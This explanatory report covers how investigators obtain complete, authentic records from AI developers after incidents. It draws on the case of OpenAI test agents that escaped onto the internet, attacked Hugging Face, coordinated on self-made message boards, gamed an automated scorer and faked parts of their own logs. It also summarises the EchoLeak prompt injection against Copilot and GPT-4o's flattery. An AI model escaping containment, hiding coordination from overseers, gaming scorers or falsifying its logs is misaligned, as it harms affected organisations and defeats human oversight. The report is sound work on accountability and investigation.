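# How AI incident investigators can get truthful data from the developers they investigate

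## What investigators need from an AI developer and how they can be misled

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm, or acted outside its permitted limits in a way that could have caused harm. Examples include a chatbot leaking a customer's bank details and a system getting out of its test environment and into another company's servers. Investigators try to establish what the system did, why, and what would prevent a repeat. They may be regulators, safety boards, prosecutors or invited research groups, but they always come from outside the developer, the company that built the system. The developer holds most of the records and may benefit if investigators never see some of them.

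### Finding causes and assigning blame

Civil aviation separates safety investigation from enforcement, which determines who broke which rule and what the penalty should be. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), a safety investigation aims only to prevent future accidents. Naming a cause does not imply fault or liability, and the investigation stays separate from any court case about blame. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* describes the same rule in the international convention on air travel. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (2022) treats its inquiries as fact-finding "with no adverse parties". It can let companies whose products played a part in the accident join the inquiry and supply technical staff, and it can remove them if they withhold information.

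A company that expects its answers to be used in a lawsuit has good reason to say as little as it can. Keeping a safety investigation separate from liability proceedings removes part of that reason. The separation is less clear in AI. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, want findings about AI incidents to hold up when challenged in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, so the records that explain a failure may also prove liability for it.

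### Three groups of causes

The records an investigator needs depend on what could have gone wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into three groups, borrowing from how safety investigators study human error. The paper covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves, and includes near misses, which the OECD calls "hazards".

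System factors are the developer's design choices, which stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its commands. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with more privileges than the task needs, or a web page containing malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted during the task, and the term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

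EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, shows how the groups fit together. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions that made Copilot give away confidential data without the user doing anything. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify a system factor, which was that the scaffolding blocked neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, and a contextual factor, which was that the attacker's text sat in an inbox Copilot could read. But they could not tell whether the model had misidentified the hidden command as its user's request, or had identified it as foreign and complied anyway. These are different faults and probably need different repairs. To determine which one occurred, an investigator needs the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning. To judge whether Microsoft's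 patch was adequate, the investigator also needs documentation of the defences before and after it.

Sometimes even the developer is unsure what caused an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users. The company could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined badly. An outsider would have needed the list of changes to form even that hypothesis.

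### The evidence and who holds it

Ezell and colleagues match each kind of record to the causes it can help to test, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun work out who can reach it and how quickly it disappears. With staff and outside bodies added, the position is roughly this:

| Evidence | Usual holder | Causes it helps to test | How an investigator loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: the system's inputs, outputs and actions, and its written reasoning where the developer keeps it | Developer; in part, the firm using the system | Prompts and retrieved text: contextual. Scaffolding logs: system. Reasoning and actions: all three | Nobody recorded them, or the developer deleted them on schedule |
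| System documentation and change logs | Developer | System | Nobody wrote the change down |
| The model itself | Developer | All three, by re-running the incident | The developer updates or retires the model |
| Training data | Developer | System | Seldom lost, but seldom within reach |
| Staff testimony | Current and former employees | Any, depending on the person's job | People forget, leave or keep quiet |
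| Outside records | Victims, cloud hosts, testing contractors | Mainly what happened, when and in what setting | Each body keeps only its own part |

Activity logs matter most for explaining why agents acted as they did. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking exercises got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs on a code sandbox, a rented space for running programs, and described the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent" driven by several OpenAI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) used transcripts, each of which is the activity log of a single run of an agent, and found that roughly 700 separate agents had taken part and had coordinated on a message board they made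 themselves. The agents' reasoning in the transcripts pointed mainly to an interest in how the automated scorer worked, rather than to stealing test solutions, the goal given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face's logs alone could hardly have settled how many agents took part or what their motive was. However, Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

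An investigator with access to the model can repeat the situation and vary it. This could help answer the question posed in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, whether a model did harm by mistake, for lack of ability, or intentionally. The investigator needs the version involved in the incident, but the developer may update or withdraw it before the inquiry. In the OpenAI case, the company deactivated, encrypted and restricted the main model after the attack. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but it meant that Wijk and colleagues could not query the model at all.

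Training data can reveal where a behaviour came from. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, wants outside investigators to be able to search this data for similar incidents during training. A more thorough test would be to remove parts of the data and check how the resulting behaviour changes.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the most durable evidence, such as training data and the model's internal parameters, often explains the most and usually stays with the developer. They add that evidence closest to the event disappears fastest. For example, the exact text the model had as input when it responded is usually lost once the request ends, unless someone had arranged to record it.

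They illustrate the consequences with an invented case. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The developer can trace the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm can show from its own logs that a suspicious document in the assistant's library does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator has only the outputs, learns that the developer has already updated the model, and reaches a low-confidence conclusion.

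Staff can explain things that are missing from the files. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the datasets that Wijk's team was reading.

Investigators can check a developer's account against outside records, and those records can support the developer. OpenAI had stated that its agents were only trying to solve the test. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud systems used a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out. Testing contractors also have relevant information. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models reached real systems during security tests, and said that the same outside partner had built all four test environments. TechSpot attributes the open route to the internet in the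 first three to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and that partner, Irregular. An investigator who heard from only one of the two companies might have come away with that company's misunderstanding. Another incident, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), happened in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, so a government body reported it.

### Five ways the data can fail

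An investigator who knows what to ask for may still be misled. The data can fail in five ways, which call for different remedies.

1. Silence. A developer discovers that its agent copied a customer's database, and tells nobody. The remedies are incentives for self-reporting, meaning that a developer tells an authority about its own incident before the authority has found it. Leniency, a reduced or cancelled sanction in return for reporting or cooperation, is one such incentive. Audits and protected informants work from the other side, by raising the discovery probability: the chance that a concealed incident comes to light by any route.
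2. False statement. A developer assures the investigator that a safeguard was running when its engineers had switched it off. Comparison with outside records can expose the falsehood, and penalties make it a worse bet.
3. Selective disclosure, which means handing over true material while holding back what would change its meaning. A developer supplies the transcripts of an agent's attack and leaves out earlier ones in which the same behaviour appeared during training. Here the investigator has to test completeness, the share of the relevant records that has actually arrived. If a gap remains, one response is an adverse inference, the assumption that the missing evidence would have been unfavourable to whoever withheld or lost it. Another is a redaction statement, a published note on whether the developer removed anything that mattered to the conclusions.
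4. Alteration or destruction. Someone edits an agent's log after the incident, or deletes it. Independent custody guards against this: a body other than the developer holds the records, or proof of their contents, so that an investigator can check their authenticity (whether a record is what the system originally wrote, unaltered). Penalties for destroying records help too.
5. Honest loss or misunderstanding. A restart wipes the last hour of a log, or the investigator misreads a term in it. Logging requirements reduce the losses, and conversations with staff correct some of the misreadings.

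A developer may not report an incident because it is unaware of it. Anthropic found its first three incidents in July 2026 by going through its own test transcripts, but a fourth, dating from January, came to light only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, which had by then contacted the FBI. Rewarding candour cannot get a company to report an incident it does not know about, but audits and better logs might help uncover it.

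A developer can also provide incomplete records without meaning to mislead. OpenAI found the first 285 or so transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later added 1,196 that it found with a simpler search for use of the message board. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence of redaction in what they received. But a search for signs of an attack will tend to miss agents that were busy with something else, and an investigator cannot easily tell whether a developer chose its search terms for convenience or to hide something. Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, in part because the containers in which the agents ran had reset. Investigators can also misunderstand the records they do receive. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on their third visit that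 it was an agent's name.

An AI system may alter its own record, a problem that older fields hardly had to consider. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, in which an agent had faked part of the log, for instance by making it look as if one command had run when another had. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests, and wherever the agents explained themselves, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than a human reader. Subtler fakes could have escaped notice. A developer that shares all its records in good faith can therefore still give investigators false data.

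### Why a developer might hold back, and why it might not

Even an ordinarily honest company can have reasons not to disclose an incident. If it reports one, it faces whatever sanction the law provides, as well as the lawsuits, lost sales and delays that follow once an incident is known. The benefits go largely to others, such as competitors who can avoid the same fault and users who can protect themselves. If the company keeps quiet, it faces consequences only if someone finds out. When discovery is unlikely enough, silence serves the company better, even if its managers sincerely want AI to be safer. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have "poor incentives" to share some of what they learn from their own incidents, and that uncertainty about legal liability further discourages full reporting. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let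 Wijk and colleagues publish no more than thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had contained over a hundred.

Developers also have reasons to tell investigators the truth. If a developer denies an incident and the victim's logs contradict it, the denial becomes a second scandal and further damages its reputation. A developer also cannot be sure that every employee who knows what happened will keep quiet. Finally, developers share an interest in safety, because when one explains a fault, others can fix it too, and a disaster at one company may bring restrictions on all of them.

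Repeated dealings also encourage honesty, because if a developer misleads a regulator or an outside evaluator this year, the same people will trust it less next year. But the investigator will need the developer's cooperation again too. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

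It is hard to tell from the published cases how much these pressures achieve. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack also covers related agent activity from May and early July, before the break-in. OpenAI deserves credit for including that, but it could hardly have kept the attack itself quiet, because the FBI had already been informed. Anthropic's conduct is better evidence for voluntary candour. It searched its own records, stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first worrying transcripts, and notified Irregular and the three affected organisations four days later. Neither case shows how often developers stay silent, because incidents that they successfully conceal are never published.

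## Getting access by agreement or by legal power

An outsider can see records on a developer's servers only if the developer agrees to show them or a law requires it to. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack have tried both approaches. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, went into OpenAI by invitation at the end of July 2026 and published four weeks later. The European Commission started with informal talks, moved on to formal requests, and in early December was still assessing the replies.

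### The terms OpenAI agreed to

On 28 July METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which sets out the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access it might need. The next day the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. In shortened form, they were:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and were any of them never meant for release?
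2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself, the ExploitGym hacking exercises, contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions have close counterparts in METR's post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The request was reasonable, since perhaps 30 to 40% of the ExploitGym targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks did much of the cheating. The answer could also shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

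The agreement left out three topics on METR's own list: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. Wijk and colleagues write that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs were also out of scope. The remaining topics mostly concerned the agents' conduct, and very little concerned OpenAI's. An investigator would have needed a different agreement to find out which design choices had made the attack possible.

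OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It explained that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal store of software packages where the agents later set up their message board, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts both support the end date. Wijk and colleagues had to take the start date on trust because checking it was out of scope.

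The dates mattered because the window didn't cover all the relevant events. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, list three occasions on which OpenAI staff came close to discovering what was going on. In late May a team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June another team, following up an automated security flag, found activity linked to the board. On 5 July an outage on the board set off a security incident. The first occasion came before the window opened, and although the other two fell inside it, none of the seven questions covered how OpenAI had handled them.

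The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They could not search the company's infrastructure themselves, so they asked for datasets and waited for staff to produce them. Storage for the message board held about 20 million entries, and the investigators worked directly with the 1.2 million that carried the agents' usual marker for a message. They examined the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication. OpenAI said that the main model, which had run about 95% of the agents, was unavailable even to its own researchers. The team had better access to people and interviewed nine researchers.

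METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000. The work could hardly have been done without this access, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), too many for a team of three to read. OpenAI's anti-hacking filters blocked some of the analysis until the company supplied a version of the model without them. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. But the team used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and because that model had run about 5% of the agents in the incident, the team could not rule out that it had misled them.

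Finally, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The two sides looked for wording that would show readers where something had been cut, and the report opens with a redaction statement. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Readers cannot tell from the text where those changes were made or how extensive they were.

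### How the findings changed as the data grew

OpenAI first offered the team two days, and nobody had planned three visits. The team got four more days because it kept acknowledging in its drafts that something was missing.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then about 1.2 million | Nothing with confidence |
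| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 1.2 million | How agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of message they sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | About 1.2 million | Who organised which projects and when, and that agents had faked parts of their own logs |

OpenAI staff had selected the first 80 transcripts. The team asked for broader data during the visit and received another 200 or so, along with the full set of messages, which arrived late on the last day. In the draft it submitted on 1 August, the team said it could draw no confident conclusions because it did not know how OpenAI had put the datasets together or what was missing from them. OpenAI gave feedback the next day and invited the team back.

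On 3 August the team sent a detailed proposal for the data it would need to be sure it had seen the whole attack. It described the proposal as optional and said it could go ahead with the existing data, as long as the report was clear about the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data and said that collecting everything would take substantial extra time.

After the second visit, the investigators reported a bigger problem: their 285 transcripts held only a minority of the activity in the attack. They had found this by tracing a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the tracing with a larger sample and found that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the team back a third time and, on 14 August, agreed to most of a revised version of the proposal it had not taken up eleven days earlier.

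Greenblatt, whom Jackson and Ford quote, wrote that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when the investigators had nearly all the transcripts. They could now see which agent had written each message and which had read it, so they could reconstruct the large joint projects to cheat the scorer that had led to the attack on Hugging Face. They also first learned about the faked commands on that visit. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have answered the fifth question, about concealment, without the most important piece of evidence.

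OpenAI may have shared the transcripts under pressure, since a published statement that the investigators had seen less than a third of the activity would have looked bad. But the company was still investigating the incident itself during these weeks, and may simply not have found the transcripts until mid-August. In either case, the investigators' freedom to describe the gaps in their data was useful, because it gave OpenAI a reason to fill them before publication.

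The team published on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own account of the incident, which drew partly on the team's work. The team had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking its claims was out of scope.

### What critics said, and METR's answer

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with letting outsiders in, and they call the three researchers some of the most respected in their field. They also accept that there could be legitimate reasons for some of the limits. But they object that a company with a great deal at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw", and say it will do so again unless something changes. The three researchers had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, and relied so heavily on AI to read them that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Cotra, one of the three, agreed that nobody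 should have to depend on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily.

In their defence, the investigators say that OpenAI was very forthcoming. The record largely supports this, since the company eventually shared about sixteen times as many transcripts as it had at first, all with the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also say they worry about deterring future invitations, and they describe the exercise as an excellent precedent.

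Even if both parts are true, the critics' concern remains. If investigators need to stay welcome, readers have some reason to discount a mild conclusion, even an honest one. We can also infer little from this precedent about a developer with something worse to hide, which could refuse to invite anyone or end access after two days. The agreement did not oblige OpenAI to offer the second and third visits, and the most valuable findings came from the third. The investigators learned a good deal by invitation in this case, but their access depended on OpenAI's goodwill at every step.

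### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

A standing arrangement avoids some of this bargaining, because the outsiders already have access when something goes wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Their tasks would include reporting incidents and checking that the company keeps its safety commitments. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work on this basis. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which has first-hand experience of an escaped agent.

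METR's terms with Anthropic are more generous than those of the OpenAI investigation. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was redacted.

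METR had been working inside Anthropic since the summer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, much longer than the six days at OpenAI. It involved about fifteen interviews and no payment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of a report that the public had seen only in redacted form. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, an objection that would have been hard to make from public documents alone.

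The same access has been much less useful to everyone else. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic later declined to show this evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, as White (2026) told the committee's chair in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Both METR reports concern the pace and risks of automated research, not the incidents in which Claude models reached real systems, so they don't show whether the arrangement would work for an incident investigation.

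Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that the plan would fail for lack of independence, staff and authority. To question METR's independence, Gyges quotes its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors, while Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

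The October terms addressed part of this criticism by ruling out a veto. METR also raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, so it does not need Anthropic's fees. But the social ties remain, and Anthropic still decides whether the access continues. The bank comparison is a poor description of the legal position, though it describes the daily work quite well.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. With several assessors, the developer depends less on its relationship with any one of them, and the public can compare their accounts. But an agreed scope can exclude the same things the July agreement did, so assessors who expect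 to investigate incidents should have that work written into the scope.

### What European law can compel

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission two powers that matter to an incident investigator. Article 91 lets the Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical and safety documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, and any further information needed to assess the developer's compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if the information it received was not enough, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does this work. Pisonero Hernández puts its staff at about 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety.

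The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, specifies what access the Commission can demand under Article 92. The demand can cover source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can include every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set a deadline and minimum standards for speed and capacity, so it would not have to ask for a higher limit as Wijk's team did. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators looked at. Wijk and colleagues, who worked on OpenAI's premises with OpenAI's models, had no comparable protection.

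The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. In judging their independence, it considers shared staff or funding and any contract with a developer during at least the previous twelve months. The developer may object to an expert but does not choose one. These rules address the critics' main complaint about the OpenAI investigation. They might also create a shortage of qualified evaluators, because those that had spent the past year working inside an AI company would know best where to look but would have that contract counted against them.

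In practice the Commission has moved through these steps slowly. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that it was discussing the incidents with both companies on 1 August, the day before its enforcement powers began. Late that month it sent its first formal requests under the Act to leading developers, whom it did not name, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 9 October it convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which models had escaped control. A few days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic specifically.

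According to that report, as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office made formal requests after judging those documents insufficient. The requests cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. As of 6 December, it was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal proceedings, which can end in a fine, might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", so it had not yet used its far-reaching powers under Article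 92 in these cases.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The Commission may have less power over these incidents than the rules appear to give it. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and lawyers told reporters in October that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents.

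There are decent arguments on the other side. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. Article 2 also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape from a simulation does not fit that definition well.

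The answer may depend on the model. OpenAI described the main model in the attack as a research model that it did not intend to release, which closely fits the exemption. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on public sale. If the exemption protects only models that have not reached the market, the Commission's legal position would be strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was behind about 5% of the agents, and weakest for the research model, which was behind almost all the rest. That would be an odd result for a law about the risks of powerful AI, since developers often test their most capable systems internally before release. An investigator relying on the Act should expect a developer to invoke the exemption early, and should base the first request on the developer's duties for models it already sells.

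### Inquiries in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 92, so inquiries there rely on more general powers. A Senate committee can subpoena documents and witnesses. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to answer detailed written questions. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, about chatbots that act as companions. State attorneys general can demand documents and testimony under their own consumer protection laws.

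These powers are good for establishing who at a company knew what, and when. Investigators could use them to obtain the warnings from May, June and early July that fell outside METR's agreement with OpenAI. They are less suited to finding out why a model behaved as it did, which takes transcripts, experiments and people who can interpret both. An attorney general will also usually need grounds to suspect that the company misled or harmed consumers, and an agent's attack on another business during a test does not clearly provide such grounds.

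### What each route gains and loses

Invitation has been by far the fastest route. Wijk and colleagues agreed terms, made three visits and published within 28 days. The Commission was still reading replies four months after its talks with the companies became public. Speed matters when evidence disappears or a fault could recur in the next model. Embedded evaluators could be faster still, because they already have their laptops and know whom to ask, but nobody has yet published an incident investigation done this way.

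Legal power could give investigators the deepest access, but it has so far produced the least that the public can see. Under Article 92, evaluators could get access to a model's weights and the infrastructure around it, which the investigators OpenAI invited could not access. The AI Office found the documents it received voluntarily inadequate, and it is not yet known whether the ones it compelled are better. OpenAI's invited investigators had unredacted reasoning from more than a thousand agents, but only on questions that OpenAI had accepted.

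It is harder to judge which approach gets more candid answers. Researchers at OpenAI talked freely to people from their own field who had no power to punish anyone. People questioned by an authority that can fine their employer are likely to answer through lawyers, and to answer only what it asks. But an invited investigator who hears a false answer can do little except publish it, whereas a company that misleads the Commission risks a fine. So an invited investigator probably learns more from a developer that is willing to talk, and only legal compulsion works on one that is not.

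The two routes can also support each other. A developer that expects a formal demand has more reason to offer good terms first, and an authority that has read an independent report knows what to demand. OpenAI may have had the Commission in mind when it made its invitation in August, but nothing it has published confirms this or rules it out.

### Terms to secure before starting

Investigators have the most bargaining power before the work begins, when the developer still wants credit for inviting them. Experience at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests getting the terms below in writing. An authority with legal powers can include most of them in its formal request.

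- **Preservation.** Ask the developer to stop routine deletion and keep a working copy of every model involved, before negotiating anything else. If a model is too dangerous to leave running, ask for supervised use of it.
- **Questions.** Start from your own list and include the developer's conduct: what warnings it had, who saw them and what they did. Keep the right to add questions, and to publish any that the developer refused.
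- **Dates.** Begin with the earliest known sign of the behaviour and end when the last affected system is secure. Reserve the right to move both dates if the evidence points outside them.
- **Selection of data.** Get the search terms behind every dataset, and the right to run searches of your own. If the developer has to run them for you, watch it happen.
- **Return visits.** Agree on them at the outset, with a deadline for the developer to answer requests for data. At OpenAI the third visit mattered most, and the original plan did not include it.
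- **People.** Secure interviews with the staff who built the datasets and with those who handled the early warnings, without their managers in the room.
- **Tools.** Settle computing capacity, speed limits and safety filters before the first day. Where security allows, use a model from another company to check the analysis.
- **Notes.** Keep control of your own drafts. Wijk's team wrote its first draft on OpenAI's premises and received the file from OpenAI the next morning.
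- **Publication.** Accept no veto. Limit redactions to categories named in advance, set a time limit for the developer's review, and keep the right to say that a redaction was unjustified.
- **Money and ties.** Take no fee from the developer, and disclose free services, shared offices and personal relationships before a critic does.

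## Checking that the data are complete and authentic

A developer can agree to every term on that list and still hand over only part of the relevant records, sometimes without knowing it. At OpenAI, nothing in the first 285 transcripts revealed that most of the agents' activity was missing. The investigators found out by comparing the transcripts with a second set of records. Their procedure would work in most investigations:

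1. Ask how the developer selected the dataset: which systems it searched, for which dates, with which search terms, and what it left out.
2. Find a second source that recorded the same events by a different route, and work out what should appear in both.
3. Draw a random sample from the second source.
4. Look for each sampled item in the developer's dataset.
5. Estimate the gap from the share that is missing, with a margin of error.
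6. Ask for the missing records, then repeat the test on the enlarged dataset with a fresh sample.

An investigator can check whether the developer's records are genuine by sampling from its dataset and looking for matches in another source. A test of completeness must instead sample from the other source and look for matches in the developer's dataset, because a sample of that dataset can't include records the developer never supplied.

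### Tracing messages to the agents that wrote them

At OpenAI, the second source was the agents' message board. An agent must have written each message, so a complete set of transcripts would show each one being written. On their second visit, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random, leaving out fragments of files, and had an AI system search the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They judged that 15 of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts included the writers of only 3 of those 15.

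OpenAI then searched more closely for the same 15 and found 6. It also ran a larger version of the test, drawing 2,000 messages and keeping about 300 that were very clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of these to a transcript and assumed the true share was slightly higher, because the search had overlooked some matches.

The jump from 3 to 6 shows that a failed match can result from a poor search as well as a missing record. Before telling a developer that its data are incomplete, an investigator should have someone search again for the items that did not match. The developer is a good choice for this because it knows its own systems and wants fewer records to be missing.

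For the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, the team drew 100 new messages from 7 to 13 July and told the AI system to keep trying different methods when a search failed. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For six more it found the agent responsible but not the action, and it could not trace the last one. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so one message was probably counted twice. This hardly affects the result.)

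Agents had written some of the near misses during work that a container reset later wiped from their transcripts. Others were written between half an hour and three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended, so the transcript had probably been cut short. The team therefore reported both the share of relevant board activity whose agents were in the final dataset (well over 95%) and the share of the activity that was itself in the dataset (a bit over 90%). A separate estimate, based on how much running time the resets had erased, put the loss from resets at 3 to 4%, which is consistent with these figures. Other investigators should report both figures too, because a dataset can include every agent involved and still be missing a critical period of their work.

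### How much a sample can prove

The intervals below show how far each result could be from the true share by chance alone. They use the standard exact method for proportions. If the true share were at the lower limit, a result at least as high as the one observed would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, a result at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Test | Traced | Share | 95% interval |
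|---|---|---|---|
| First set, the team's search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| First set, OpenAI's closer search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| First set, OpenAI's larger sample | about 75 of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Final set, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| Final set, agent found | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95% to almost 100% |

After the second visit, the team wrote that its transcripts seemed to hold a minority of the attack. That was just about justified with 3 matches out of 15, since the upper end of the interval was below half, but no longer justified with 6, because the transcripts could then have held two thirds of the activity. Only OpenAI's larger sample showed that the team was right.

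The first sample was too small because only 15 of its 100 messages concerned the attack. An investigator should base the sample size on how many relevant records are needed. If about 15% of messages are relevant, a sample of 2,000, the size OpenAI drew, would contain about 300 relevant ones. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes roughly four times as many records.

Even if every record in a random sample is present, others may be missing. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the missing share. If a share *m* of the records is missing, the chance that *n* randomly chosen records are all present is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *m* gives a limit of about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. So if an investigator traces all 100 records in a sample, up to about 3% of the full set could still be missing. On a board with more than 70,000 messages and files, that is about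 2,000 of them. Lowering the limit to 1% requires a sample of 300 records, all of them present.

The final test at OpenAI had one failure, so its limit is slightly higher, at just over 5% missing. "Well over 95%" is a fair best estimate, but the sample alone does not quite guarantee it.

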